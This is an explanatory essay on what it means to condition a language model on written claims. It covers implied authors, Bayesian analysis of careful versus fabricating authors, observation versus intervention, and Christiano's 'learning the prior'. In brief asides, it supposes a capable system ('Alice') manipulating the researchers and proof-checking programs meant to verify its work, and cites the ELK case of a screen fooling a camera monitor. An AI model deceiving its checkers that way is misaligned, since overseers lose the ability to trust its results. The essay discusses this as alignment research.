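# Conditioning a language model on claims: assuming the claims true or assuming an author wrote them

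## Predicting text and assuming that it is true

People usually condition a language model on a set of claims by giving it the claims in writing and reading what it predicts will come next. They do this when they want to know what would follow if the claims were true. But the model receives only a text in which someone makes the claims, and the most likely continuation of that text may not describe a world where they are true. The difference is often harmless, since people who write down plain facts mostly get them right. It grows when the claims are surprising, when the text resembles the work of careless or dishonest writers, or when it is hard to think of anyone who would have written it.

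### How a base model continues a prompt

A language model computes probabilities for text. In a phase called pre-training, its developers train it on a very large number of documents, such as books, news articles, code and forum conversations. They give it the first part of a document, compare its prediction of the next piece with the piece that actually follows, and adjust the model's internal numbers to improve the prediction. A base model has gone through pre-training and no later phase. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, uses the term this way.

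The pieces are tokens, meaning words or parts of words, and the text that a user supplies is the prompt. For a prompt x the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a longer continuation y, made up of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, is then a product:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

To get text out, software picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the prompt and runs the model again. One prompt therefore leads to a whole distribution of continuations, and two runs can end in quite different documents. (At a setting called temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token.)

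For a base model, the prompt is the opening of a document, and nothing in this procedure marks it as a fact, a question or an instruction. Predicting the rest well can still require a lot of knowledge. Marks and colleagues give the example of a worked solution to 347 × 28, which a model can continue correctly only if it can multiply. They also show how the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a short story about a woman who asks a former colleague to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. They argue that completing the story requires a model of what both characters believe and want, and of the story's "implicit author".

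An implied author here is the kind of writer, with particular beliefs and aims, that best explains a given text, whether or not such a person exists. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposed that something like an implied author governs how truthful a model's output is. On this hypothesis, truthful writers share recognisable features, untruthful writers share others, and the model learns to tell the groups apart. The researchers found that they could predict from a model's internal state whether its answer would be truthful before it answered, and that further training on one set of facts made it more truthful on topics outside that set. Both findings fit the hypothesis, but a model that represented truth directly, without representing an author, might also produce them.

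Most people have only used assistants, which are base models with further training, called post-training. In post-training, developers lay out the input as a dialogue between a user and a character, the Assistant, and adjust the model to make helpful and accurate replies by that character more probable. Someone who gives an assistant some premises and a question will normally get an answer, or a warning that a premise looks false, because post-training has made such replies likely. A base model is simpler to reason about, partly because it has no such default. Marks and colleagues hold that an assistant still predicts text, specifically the text of one character, though they are unsure how complete this account is. Post-training may also disturb the link between what a model represents and what it answers. According to *Represented but misread* (2026), it makes models worse at judging whether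 a human or an AI wrote a text, even though the evidence is in the text itself.

### Three claims about a superconductor

Suppose that someone gives a base model this text:

> 1. A cheap copper-based ceramic conducts electricity without resistance at room temperature.
> 2. Within five years, cable made from it will cost less than aluminium cable.
> 3. Utilities will then be able to send power across a continent without losing any of it.
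>
> What will power grids look like in 2040?

Materials that conduct without resistance (superconductors) do exist, but the established ones need either deep cold or enormous pressure. The claim about the ceramic would be sensational, and the claims about cable and utilities depend on it. The document might go on like this:

> By 2040 most new long-distance lines use the ceramic. Desert solar plants cover evening demand two time zones away. Much of the old network is still standing because replacing it takes decades. Planning permission now delays more projects than the cost of cable does.

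Or it might go on like this:

> The power companies hope you never ask. 4. Engineers have known about this material since 2011. 5. A retired electrician in Ohio already heats his house with it. Read on for nine more inventions they buried.

Both passages are reasonable predictions, but they predict different things. Let C be the event that the three claims are true. Let T be the event that somebody wrote a text with these words and that it ended up among the documents that developers collect. The passage about desert solar plants comes from conditioning on C, and it describes what the world would be like if the claims were true, regardless of who wrote the list or whether anyone did. The passage about buried inventions comes from conditioning on T, which is good evidence of a certain sort of website, since unsourced lists of amazing discoveries appear on such sites whether or not anyone has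 discovered anything.

A base model is trained for the second task, predicting how a text continues. It will assign some probability to both continuations and some to others, such as a physics worksheet, a science-fiction novel or a newsletter for investors, roughly according to how often similar text leads into each.

Predicting how a text continues can differ from assuming its claims are true, even when they are true. Even if the website happened to describe a real discovery, its next line would still be about the retired electrician. A user who wants the forecast needs both true claims and an author who would go on to forecast well. Conditioning on the text and conditioning on the claim give roughly the same answer when the implied author is careful, sincere and human.

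### The data collection as a camera

*Conditioning Predictive Models*, by Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), gives the fullest account of what a prompt can and cannot convey. It starts from a thought experiment in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano and others. A model learns to predict the footage from a camera pointed at a diamond in a vault. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen in front of the lens, the footage can look the same as if the diamond were still there, so the model can predict the footage perfectly even though the diamond is gone.

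Hubinger and colleagues argue that, for a language model, the camera is the entire procedure that turns the world into training data. People write about some of the events that happen, and also about things that never happened. Some of this writing reaches the internet, where a program downloads part of it, filters it and cuts it into tokens. To predict the camera's output well, a model has to keep track of both the world and the camera, because both shape the data. The model also has to estimate when someone collected a document.

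They picture the model as a network of hidden states, each representing some aspect of the world, which it uses to predict the most likely observations. A prompt fixes some of the observations. The model infers the hidden states most likely to have produced them, a step they call "back inference", and then predicts the text those states would produce next. Later observations can therefore be evidence about earlier facts. For example, if someone digs up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, it was very probably in the ground yesterday.

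The model's inferences depend on what other information it has, and users can easily guess wrong about that. The paper gives the example of Hubinger himself moving away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he moved to be near his family. A model with the information that he grew up there would need another explanation, and might infer that there had been an earthquake.

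In the case of the ceramic, the observation is the list. Someone may have written it to summarise a laboratory's discovery, or because a website needed an article by a deadline. The model weighs such histories by how likely each is to begin with and how likely each is to produce exactly this text. A user cannot directly set "the ceramic works" to true, and can condition on that fact only to the extent that some observation implies it. Hubinger and colleagues call conditioning on an observation an "observation conditional", and they contrast it with the conditional one would like to have, on the fact itself.

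A user could try to strengthen the evidence by putting the name of a physics journal above the list, but anyone can type that name. The paper notes that, similarly, the words "New York Times" in a prompt are weaker evidence than an article observed at the newspaper's own web address. If the training documents came with their addresses attached, a user could condition on the address. But the address is still only an observation, and someone could have faked it or attached it to the wrong document. Better evidence therefore makes the unwanted histories less likely but doesn't rule them out.

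This problem can remain even when a model has a separate input for observations about the world. The forum post *Conditioning Generative Models* imagines such a model, with a second input for the opening of a text. The text introduces Alice as the world's best researcher on making AI safe. To rule out that Alice is merely overconfident, the post adds the observation that she has solved 47 open problems and that three proof-checking programs and seven respected researchers have confirmed the solutions. The post concedes that this might not be enough, since a sufficiently powerful Alice could have manipulated the researchers and the programs. The user has told the model only that the checks succeeded, which could be true even if the solutions were wrong.

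### Small tests of the picture

Hubinger and colleagues tried the idea on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old. When they gave it only the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" (alignment means making AI systems pursue what people intend), it wrote that unfortunately there was no single solution, which is a good prediction of what such a document would contain. When the heading also described the document as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research organisation, the model wrote an introduction promising a full solution.

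The authors knew that the model had predicted an article claiming to solve the problem, but not whether the article was the model's best attempt at solving it. Each result also came from a single run at temperature zero, and the model had been through post-training. They tried some of the prompts on an older base model, which mostly repeated itself, though it too did not seem to predict a real solution under that heading.

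Someone who wants a forecast might date a document 2040 so that the model predicts what people will write then. Hubinger and colleagues think that models of the time instead mostly predicted present-day text written as if it came from the future. In a second set of informal tests, GPT-3.5 tended to use "today" to mean the actual present even when the instructions set a later date. A related model, asked whether newspaper excerpts were authentic, often rejected an article dated after 2022 that it had accepted with an earlier date.

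The results were inconsistent. The model could reject an article dated 2050 but accept the same article dated 2100, and it accepted a report of snow in New York in July. The authors only weakly believe that the model treated text about the future as fiction. They had earlier used a future date as their example of a helpful prompt, but removed the example after further checks left them unsure that the effect was real.

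### Whether models infer anything

The July snow gives reason to doubt that a language model infers the events behind an article, since a model that did so should have taken the weather into account. Hubinger and colleagues include "a loose collection of heuristics" in their list of rival descriptions of a language model. They offer the network of hidden states as a way of thinking about prediction, without evidence that a model contains one. A commenter on *Conditioning Generative Models* asked why anyone expects a model to simulate a world at all, and pointed to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins without simulating how they fold.

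*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) adds to the doubt. It tests whether models follow what is true or what sounds true. The prompt contained claims that are obviously true or obviously false, such as that the Renaissance began in Japan. The test claims were common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. A model that had picked up only how true a claim sounds would do badly on these. During pre-training, models switched back and forth between following what is true and following what sounds true, so more training did not steadily make them better at distinguishing the two. The experiment tested judgements about claims, not guesses about authors. Still, a claim about a room-temperature superconductor sounds false to most readers, and a model might respond to how false it sounds without inferring anything about laboratories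 or websites.

Hubinger and colleagues do argue for part of their picture. They find it implausible that a capable model would represent only the author of a text and ignore the rest of the world, as some people suppose, because what people write depends on what is going on around them. To predict an engineer's article on power grids, a model needs some knowledge of power grids. They expect a model to represent the writer's immediate surroundings in more detail than distant matters. This argument is about what good prediction requires, and it doesn't show how any particular model meets that requirement.

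The camera picture remains useful even if no model carries out the inference step by step. Pre-training rewards predicting collected text by whatever means, so the picture describes what a perfect predictor would do and what training pushes towards. Better prediction therefore will not necessarily close the gap between T and C. A stronger base model might write a more convincing fifth item for the list of buried inventions. The picture also suggests testing whether the continuation changes when the claims stay the same but the signs of who wrote them change.

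### Wanting a best judgement

A planner at a grid company might want to know what to build if the ceramic turns out to be real. A large model has learned about transmission lines, the cost of materials and how slowly utilities replace equipment, and she wants it to apply all of that to her premises. If the model continues her prompt in the voice of the retired electrician, she loses a minute. A continuation in the style of an investors' newsletter would be worse, because it would look like the forecast she asked for while repeating the optimism of people who sell shares in cable companies. The model might be able to produce a better answer, but it would give the newsletter's because it predicts the text that is likely to follow her prompt.

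A more capable model does not remove this difficulty. Hubinger and colleagues note that if a model predicts only what people might plausibly write at present, a user cannot get it to produce work that no such person could do, even if the model is able to do it. A user could make the prompt so extraordinary that only a brilliant author could have written it, but then the most likely author may no longer be human.

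Plain requests for predictions run into the same uncertainty. The forum post *Taking LLMs Seriously (As Language Models)* describes asking ChatGPT for news articles from 2030 and not knowing whether the result is extrapolation, science fiction or text that training has made pleasant to read. A base model avoids the last of these, but it draws conclusions from the layout of a prompt's heading and from which details the user left out. The author wants a model whose users know what they are getting. That seems the right goal, and it does not favour either kind of conditioning. Someone who studies websites full of miracle inventions, for example, would want the passage about the electrician.

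Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) come closest to putting the distinction in these terms, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They propose training a new kind of predictor on records that separate "source S asserted X" from "X is true". The first kind of record, a communication act, states that someone made a claim and leaves open whether the claim is correct. Their example is the Flat Earth Society's statement that the Earth constantly accelerates upward. The record that the society said this would be true, but the predictor could still give the acceleration itself a negligible probability. *The Scientist AI*, from LawZero, where Bengio and several of his co-authors work, similarly distinguishes "Newton has an apple" from a record that Newton said he had one in 1666.

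Under this scheme, the planner could ask about the ceramic as a fact. Bengio and colleagues note that if she asked in the form of a communication act, she would learn only what a person would say. But their paper proposes a system and does not measure how existing base models treat the claims in a prompt. It sets requirements for sorting documents into the two kinds of record and does not give a complete procedure for it.

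## The probability argument for treating a written claim as a true one

Text can be evidence about the world because people write some things more often when they are true than when they are false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how strong that evidence is. From here on, let C be just the opening claim of the superconductor list, that the ceramic works, and let W be the event that somebody wrote this claim and that it ended up in the training data. Then

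P(C | W) = P(W | C) · P(C) / [P(W | C) · P(C) + P(W | not C) · P(not C)]

P(C) is the prior, the probability of the claim before anyone reads the text. P(W | C) is the chance that someone writes the claim if it is true, and P(W | not C) is the chance that someone writes it if it is false. Dividing this formula by the matching one for "not C" gives a shorter version in terms of odds:

P(C | W) / P(not C | W) = [P(C) / P(not C)] · [P(W | C) / P(W | not C)]

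The last factor is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often people would write the claim if it were true than if it were false. Reading the claim multiplies the odds that it is true by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged and a ratio of 100 makes them a hundred times higher.

Bovens and Hartmann, in *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, use the same two probabilities to describe a source of information. They use "truth-teller" for a source that is always right and "randomizer" for one that flips a coin to affirm or deny each statement. A reader can be certain of what a truth-teller reports, but a randomizer's report doesn't change the reader's confidence, and a report from a source that is right less often than a coin flip lowers it. So the same sentence can be strong evidence or none, depending on who the reader thinks wrote it.

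### When the two kinds of conditioning agree

The planner at the grid company needs more than a high value of P(C | W). She is interested in other facts that depend on the claim, such as whether a factory can draw the ceramic into long wires. Call one such fact x. Assuming that the claim is true gives P(x | C), whereas conditioning on the text gives probabilities for the words that come next. The two match if three things hold:

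- The author never writes C when it is false, so P(W | not C) = 0.
- Given that C is true, the chance that the author writes it does not depend on anything else about the world, so P(W | C, x) = P(W | C) for every x.
- The continuation reports the world and not only the author's opinions, so the probability that it states x is P(x | W).

If the author never writes C falsely, then W guarantees C, and Bayes' rule gives

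P(x | W) = P(x | W, C) = P(x | C) · P(W | C, x) / P(W | C)

When the decision to write depends only on C, the two probabilities of writing cancel, which leaves P(x | W) = P(x | C). A reader should therefore believe x with probability P(x | C). This result applies to a model's output only if the next words state x with that same probability, so the continuation has to report on the world.

This last requirement is hard to meet for forecasts, because an engineer who writes today cannot look up the power grid of 2040. Suppose she thinks there is a 70% chance that ceramic lines will dominate by then. She will write that they will "probably" dominate, and a model that predicts her well will produce that sentence nearly every time. If someone sampled a hundred continuations, nearly all of them would agree, even though the engineer had real doubts. The best that the planner can hope for is a good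 forecaster's judgement, with the uncertainty expressed in the wording.

### Accurate statements that carry extra information

An author can also mislead a reader without writing anything false. Grünwald and Halpern (2003), in *Updating Probabilities*, studied this case using an agent who receives accurate information that the actual world belongs to some set U. They ask whether "observing U is the same as discovering that U is true", and often it isn't.

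Their best-known example is the Monty Hall puzzle. There is a car behind one of three doors and a goat behind each of the others. You pick door 1. The host, Monty, knows where the car is, and he opens door 3 to show a goat. You now know that the car is behind door 1 or door 2, and if you condition on that alone, each has probability 1/2. But if the car is behind door 2, Monty had to open door 3, while if it is behind door 1, he could have opened either of the others. Suppose that he tosses a coin when he has a choice. Then

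P(car behind door 2 | Monty opens door 3) = (1/3 · 1) / (1/3 · 1 + 1/3 · 1/2) = 2/3

and you should switch to door 2. Monty has shown you something true. The mistake is to ignore how he decides what to show, which Grünwald and Halpern call his protocol. They describe the faulty calculation as conditioning in a "naive space", which contains only the possible positions of the car. A "sophisticated space" also contains what Monty would do in each case, and conditioning there gives the right answer. A perfect predictor of text would work in the sophisticated space, with writers in Monty's place. The planner's question is about the naive one.

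The two calculations agree when the chance of receiving the information is the same in every world where the information is true. For any two possible worlds w and w′ in U,

P(observe U | w) = P(observe U | w′)

Statisticians call this condition coarsening at random. A mechanism replaces the exact state of the world with a coarser description, and it is equally likely to produce that description in every world that fits it. This requirement is equivalent to P(W | C, x) = P(W | C).

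Suppose a trade magazine never prints a false discovery, and that if the ceramic works, there is a 50% chance that a factory already makes wire from it. Because cable makers buy most of the advertisements, the editors report the discovery with probability 80% if the wire exists and 20% if it doesn't. Someone who simply assumes that the ceramic works should give the wire a probability of 50%. Someone who reads about it in the magazine should give it 80%, and so should a model that predicts the magazine well. For the planner's question, the 80% forecast would be too optimistic about the supply of cable, even though everything in the prompt was true.

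Grünwald and Halpern show that coarsening at random is hard to satisfy when messages overlap, meaning that more than one can be true at once. A speaker who must choose between messages A and B has to give A when only A is true. To satisfy the condition for A, he must also give A when both are true. He then gives B only when A is false, so his chance of giving B when it is true depends on whether A is also true. No rule for opening doors lets Monty satisfy the condition. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) has a similar example in which a speaker reports that a die roll is either between 1 and 4 or between 3 and 6, choosing at random if both are true. Naive conditioning on "between 1 and 4" gives each number a probability of 1/4, but the correct probabilities are 1/3 each for 1 and 2, and 1/6 each for 3 and 4.

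Writers have more freedom than Monty because they can stay silent. Grünwald and Halpern describe one procedure that always satisfies the condition: choose a question without regard to the state of the world, then report the true answer, whatever it is. An encyclopedia editor who works through all known ceramics in alphabetical order comes close to this. Someone who compiles a list of amazing discoveries instead chooses questions because their answers are amazing.

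The messages alone do not show which kind of selection produced them. Grünwald and Halpern cite a theorem by Gill, van der Laan and Robins that, with finitely many worlds and messages, any pattern of message frequencies is compatible with coarsening at random. In one of their examples, some patients leave a drug trial early, and the blood pressure of those who stayed does not show whether the drug worked equally well for those who left. Likewise, articles about discoveries do not show how many discoveries nobody wrote about, or how those differed. A language model might learn some of this indirectly, for instance from later articles about overlooked work.

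### A careful author and a fabricator

Now let authors make mistakes. Suppose that the prior of C is 1%, and that a careful author writes C with probability 0.5 if it is true and 0.005 if it is false. If the author is certainly careful,

P(C | W) = (0.01 · 0.5) / (0.01 · 0.5 + 0.99 · 0.005) = 0.005 / 0.00995 ≈ 50%

Before this author wrote the claim, the odds against it were 99 to 1. The author is a hundred times as likely to write the claim when it is true as when it is false, so reading it only brings the odds to about even.

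Suppose next that 10% of authors are fabricators, who write C with probability 0.5 whether it is true or false. (In Bovens and Hartmann's terms they are randomizers.) The reader does not know which kind of author wrote the text. Of 200,000 occasions on which someone could write a claim of this sort, 180,000 would involve careful authors and 20,000 fabricators. The table shows how many times the claim appears in writing.

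| Author | Claim true | Claim false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 900 | 891 | 1,791 |
| Fabricator | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Both | 1,000 | 10,791 | 11,791 |

The claim is true in 1,000 of the 11,791 texts, or 8.5%, and fabricators wrote 10,000, or 85%. Fabricators are a small minority of authors, but they are most of the authors who write this sentence. The planner hoped for a careful author who is right, but only 900 of the texts, fewer than 8%, come from one.

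For ordinary claims, the same mixture of authors does little harm. If the prior probability of C were 90%, reading C would raise it to almost 99%, and the probability of a fabricator would rise only from 10% to 11%. So a user who has tried only ordinary claims can conclude that a model treats the claims in a prompt as true, and be quite wrong about how it will treat a list of surprising ones.

### What a longer list does

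Suppose the same author adds another claim of the same kind but unrelated to the ceramic, say a cheap battery that never wears out. The probability of C falls from 8.5% to 1.2%, because the second claim raises the probability of a fabricator from 85% to 99.6%. A careful author writes any one claim of this kind, true or false, with probability 0.00995, and so writes both with probability about 0.0001. A fabricator writes both with probability 0.25, so the pair multiplies the odds that the author is a fabricator by about 2,500.

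So a longer list can make each claim on it less credible, even if fabricators are rare. The next table gives the probability of C after one, two and three independent claims by the same author, for different shares of fabricators.

| Share of fabricators | One claim | Two claims | Three claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 48% | 15% | 1.4% |
| 1% | 34% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 8.5% | 1.2% | 1.0% |

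If one author in a thousand is a fabricator, that possibility has little effect when there is a single claim, but with three claims the author is almost certainly a fabricator. The values don't fall below the prior of 1% because a fabricator's claim is no evidence for or against its truth. They would fall lower only if the reader suspected that the author preferred falsehoods.

E. T. Jaynes discusses this effect in *Mrs Stewart’s telepathic powers*, a section of the chapter *Queer uses for probability theory* (2012). In a reported experiment, Mrs Stewart guessed 9,410 of 37,100 cards correctly, where chance would give about 7,420. If chance and telepathy were the only possible explanations, telepathy would be practically certain. Jaynes adds others, including recording errors, tricks with a mirror and leaving out the bad days, and calls them all "deception". Each could produce such a report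 about as easily as telepathy could, and he considers each more likely than telepathy to begin with. More impressive results would therefore persuade him of deception. He notes that Laplace recognized two centuries ago that people who tell of miracles make their listeners suspect error or lies.

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) gives a related result for repeated observations in archaeology, law and cryptography. If a single hidden failure could explain all the observations, further agreement between them can lower confidence in the conclusion. In a list of claims, the corresponding hidden failure is an unreliable author.

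The result depends on one person having written everything. If two separately chosen authors from the same population both write that the ceramic works, the probability that it does rises to 46%. Bovens and Hartmann assume independent sources throughout, and in their model the reports are also more likely to be true if they fit together. They imagine searching for a corpse on a map of Tokyo with 100 equally likely squares. Two sources each name an area, and the areas overlap in ten squares. If each source is ten times as likely to name its area when the corpse is there as when it isn't, their formula gives a 79% probability that the corpse is in the overlap when each area has 20 squares, and 90% when each has 11.

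The claims in the superconductor list also fit together, since cheap cable requires a ceramic that works. Suppose the claim about cable has a 50% chance of being true if the ceramic works and no chance otherwise. If we are certain the author is careful, adding the claim about cable raises the probability that the ceramic works from 50% to 98%. If there is a 10% chance the author is a fabricator, adding it lowers that probability from 8.5% to 5.3%. This drop is smaller than the one caused by the battery claim, but the probability still falls because a fabricator can write claims that fit together as easily as claims that don't.

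Outside confirmation raises the probability more. If a reliable laboratory verified the ceramic, the probability of the battery claim would rise from 1.2% back to 8.5%, the value it would have if the author had written nothing else. Both kinds of author write true claims equally often, so the ceramic claim, once verified, would no longer count against the battery claim. Jaynes describes a similar case. He and a colleague reported that a new way of analysing signals was better by orders of magnitude, and at first people did not believe them, though he thinks they would have believed a 50% improvement at once. The two won readers over by giving away programs that let doubters check the method on their own data.

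Putting familiar facts at the top of the list would be an easier way for a user to gain trust, but only if fabricators tended to get those facts wrong or leave them out. In the worked example, fabricators write true claims exactly as often as careful authors do, so familiar facts would not tell them apart. Careful authors differ in that they leave out false claims. *A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events* (2016) gives some support for using familiar facts to build trust. If many witnesses report the same ordinary event, they are probably reliable, since unreliable witnesses would have disagreed more. A single report of an uncommon event can then become believable, although simple induction from n ordinary events would give the uncommon one a probability of only 1/(n + 2).

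### Why outputs can hide the difference

Someone who only reads the continuation may notice none of this. A sincere but mistaken author believes that the ceramic works and goes on as if it did. A fabricator who wants to keep his readers will probably do the same. Let y be a continuation that takes the ceramic for granted. Its probability is

P(y | W) = P(y | W, C) · P(C | W) + P(y | W, not C) · P(not C | W)

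If authors who have written the claim take it for granted 95% of the time, whether or not it is true, then P(y | W) is 95% for any value of P(C | W). The claim's probability could fall from 50% to 1.2% without changing the output. A model that assigns a very low probability to the claim about the ceramic could still produce the passage about desert solar plants and slow planning permission by predicting what an enthusiast would write.

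One can tell the cases apart by changing the author after the list. The prompt continues with a different document from the same world, written by someone who has never seen the list but is in a position to know the facts. This could be a grid operator's equipment catalogue from a few years later, cut off just before the material of the long-distance cables. If the model is assuming C, it should name the ceramic next, but if it has only inferred an author who believes C, it should name aluminium, because the catalogue's compilers don't share that author's beliefs.

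With the numbers above, suppose that the catalogue offers the ceramic exactly when the ceramic works. After one claim by an author who is certainly careful, a perfect predictor would complete the line with the ceramic in 50% of runs. With 10% fabricators, it would do so in 8.5% of runs, and after the claim about the battery, in 1.2%. A model that assumed C would do so in every run. The new author therefore lets a user estimate the model's hidden probability for the claim by counting the runs that name the ceramic.

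Such a test can go wrong in several ways. If the new document quotes the list, it may look like the start of a debunking, which is itself evidence against the claims. If the two documents seem unrelated, the list may not affect the model's prediction, and the model may write "aluminium" even where it would otherwise have treated the author as reliable. One way to detect this is to replace the list with a claim that any reader should accept, such as a well-sourced report about a new power line, and check whether the next document reflects it. Conversely, the model may write "ceramic" only because the word appeared a few lines earlier. Testing a list that denies the claim in the same words would show how much of the effect comes from repetition.

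### Conditioning on the text and intervening on it

This suspicion about authors seems open to a simple objection. The planner typed the list herself, rather than getting it from a fabricator, and her reasons had nothing to do with whether the ceramic works, so perhaps a model should not treat the list as evidence about anyone. In the theory of causation, this means treating the text as an intervention. To intervene on a variable is to set it from outside, so that its value is no longer evidence about its usual causes. The notation is do(W) for an intervention and W for an event that is only observed.

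Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explain the difference with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert then has to choose a box with no information about where the prize is, so it picks one at random. If it conditions on this choice as if the expert had made it, it assigns probability 1 to the prize being in that box. The correct probability is 1/2. Treating the choice as an intervention gives that answer, because P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ), where θ is the position of the prize and a is the choice of box.

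They also simulated a game with five slot-machine arms, in which an expert picks the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. A player who imitated the expert and counted its own past choices as evidence settled on a wrong arm in two of three runs. When it treated those choices as interventions, it ended up mostly choosing the best arm in all three. There were only a few runs, but they show how counting its own choices as evidence leads the player to mistake its guesses for an expert's knowledge and repeat them.

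The same thing can happen to a language model that reads back its own words. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that says the menu has cheeseburgers, agrees when the customer says it has tacos, and then says cheeseburgers again the next time the customer asks. They argue that the words a model generates should count as interventions and the words a user supplies as observations. The distinction doesn't matter for a single continuation of a single prompt, because sampling one token at a time from a good predictor still produces whole documents with the right frequencies. It matters when a user replies partway through or treats the model's earlier output as a finding. Hubinger and colleagues make a related point that when a model reasons in several written steps, the result can be trusted only if the model was predicting a trustworthy reasoner at each step.

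Their rule for users' words suits a customer who can see the menu. The planner hasn't seen anything; she is asking the model to suppose something. If her list counts as an ordinary observation, the model infers an author, and with the numbers above that author is probably a fabricator. If it counts as an intervention, the inference stops, but so does all support for the claim:

P(C | do(W)) = P(C) = 1%

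Intervening on the text is therefore not the same as assuming C. If there is a single claim and 10% of authors are fabricators, C has a probability of 8.5% after conditioning on the text, 1% after intervening on it, and 100% after assuming C. Intervening does return the probability that the author is a fabricator to 10%. But a careful author would then most likely find a false claim in his text that he would almost never have written himself. The claim remains as context for the next sentence, which he might well use to retract it.

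Setting the text of a claim can change the fact it describes only if the text is a cause of that fact. Whether a ceramic conducts does not depend on what anyone types, so setting the text cannot change it. Ortega and colleagues note that if the choice of box came first and determined where the prize was placed, intervening on the choice would settle where the prize is. Similarly, if a minister's signed order for new cable starts the construction, setting the text of the order to say "build" changes what happens next. For most premises that people want a model to assume, writing the premise does not make it true.

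One could instead intervene on the claim itself, written do(C), and imagine that the ceramic works by fiat. This is closer to what the planner wants, but it still differs from conditioning on C. If a miracle made one ceramic work, the power grid would change, but nobody would learn anything about physics. A real discovery would also make it more likely that similar ceramics work and that existing theories of superconductors are wrong, and both could affect what utilities build by 2040. To know what to do if the claim turns out to be true, the planner needs to condition on it.

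A base model has no separate input for any of these operations, so a prompt can only condition on W. Ortega and colleagues say that a token and its intervened version are best seen as entirely different symbols, which a model has to learn separately. They add that a model generally can't learn the intervened version from recorded behaviour alone, because hidden factors may have influenced both what people did and what happened next. In text, these factors include what the writers knew and why they were writing.

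## Lists of claims that no careful human would have written

The planner could have found all three of her claims in a newspaper. Some researchers hope to use much longer lists of what a machine has learned from more data than anyone could read. No person could have written such a list, which would make it valuable but also makes its implied author hard to guess.

### Searching for a text that helps people predict

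Paul Christiano's *Learning the prior* (2020) starts from a forecasting problem much like the planner's. Someone has a large set D of questions with known answers, such as forecasts from the last few years, and wants to answer a different set D′ about the next few. The usual method is to fit a neural network to D and run it on D′. But two networks can fit D equally well and disagree about D′, and technical details, such as a preference for small weights, determine which one training finds. Christiano objects that none of these details comes close to what a person would believe after studying D.

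If D were small, a person could study it and then answer the questions in D′. If there were too many questions in D′, people could answer a random sample, and a network trained to imitate them could answer the rest. The hard case is a D with billions of examples. For this case Christiano proposes searching for a text z, at first a few pages of background material, that gives people the lessons of D without their having to read it. It might contain methods for extrapolating trends, some assumptions, and estimates with their uncertainty. The best z is the one with the highest score

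log H(z) + Σ log H(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over every question x in D and its known answer y. H stands for a human's judgement. H(z) is the probability that a person gives to z on its face, and H(y | x, z) is the probability that the person gives to the right answer while taking z as given. This is Bayes' rule in logarithms, without the term that is the same for every z.

Beth Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, describes a simplified version in four steps:

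1. People judge how plausible various texts z are, and how plausible various answers are "assuming" z. Two models learn to predict these judgements.
2. A search uses the two models to look for the z with the highest score on D.
3. As the search moves to new texts, people judge those too, and developers retrain the models.
4. People use the best z to answer a sample of questions from D′. Another model learns to imitate them and answers the remaining questions.

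Barnes thinks it is unreasonable to ask people for probabilities directly, so in practice they would compare pairs of texts or answers. The models imitate people only on questions from the same pool as their training questions, and people, rather than the models, generalize from D to D′.

### The husky on the grass

In Barnes's example, people have to label photos of dogs by breed without knowing the breeds. Every husky in D happens to be standing on snow, but in D′ some are on grass. The text z is a set of labelling instructions. One candidate describes a husky as a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf. Another says that a photo shows a husky if many pixels in its bottom half are white. Both fit D equally well, and an ordinary network might well learn the white-pixel rule and then fail on grass. A person finds the first description far more plausible, so it gets the higher score.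 Someone following it will then probably label a husky on grass correctly.

A made-up example shows how plausibility and fit trade off in the score. Suppose a person finds the wolf description 1,000 times as plausible as the pixel rule. If both fit D equally well, the description scores higher by ln 1,000, or about 6.9. But the score counts plausibility only once and fit once for every photo. If people gave the right label a probability of 95% when using the pixel rule and 90% when using the description, the rule would gain about 0.054 per photo and have the higher score after 128 photos.

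When the dataset is large, then, good predictions can outweigh the improbability of very surprising claims. This makes the proposal interesting, because otherwise z would contain little that people did not already believe. It also means the best z may look absurd to a reader who hasn't seen how well it predicts D.

### Supposing z and guessing who wrote it

The people in this scheme condition on the claims, since they are asked what would be likely if z were true and don't need to guess at an author. Christiano writes that they can take z on faith. A labeller can apply the pixel rule without believing it, just as one can follow the rules of a game.

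Suppose the planner has the best z for power grids, with the ceramic among its claims. To avoid paying people for their judgements, she pastes z into a base model, adds her question about 2040 and reads the continuation. Neither Christiano nor Barnes suggests this shortcut, but it is an obvious one. The base model will continue z as its likely author would. A computer search chose the claims because they helped predict billions of answers, but the prompt contains only the claims. The planner could add a true note explaining that a search selected them, but anyone could type such a note, and if the model gave it any weight, it would be evidence that the claims came from a machine.

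Training on human judgements changes what the model has to predict. In the comments on his post, Christiano stresses that the model in his scheme only predicts what a person would say given x and z, and that nobody optimises it to predict the underlying data. If developers build it by training a base model further on such judgements, its target for a question about cable is the answer that somebody gave while supposing that the ceramic works. If the model treated z as the work of a crank and answered "aluminium", its prediction would be wrong, and training would correct it. For questions and texts like those in training, this training should remove the problem on average.

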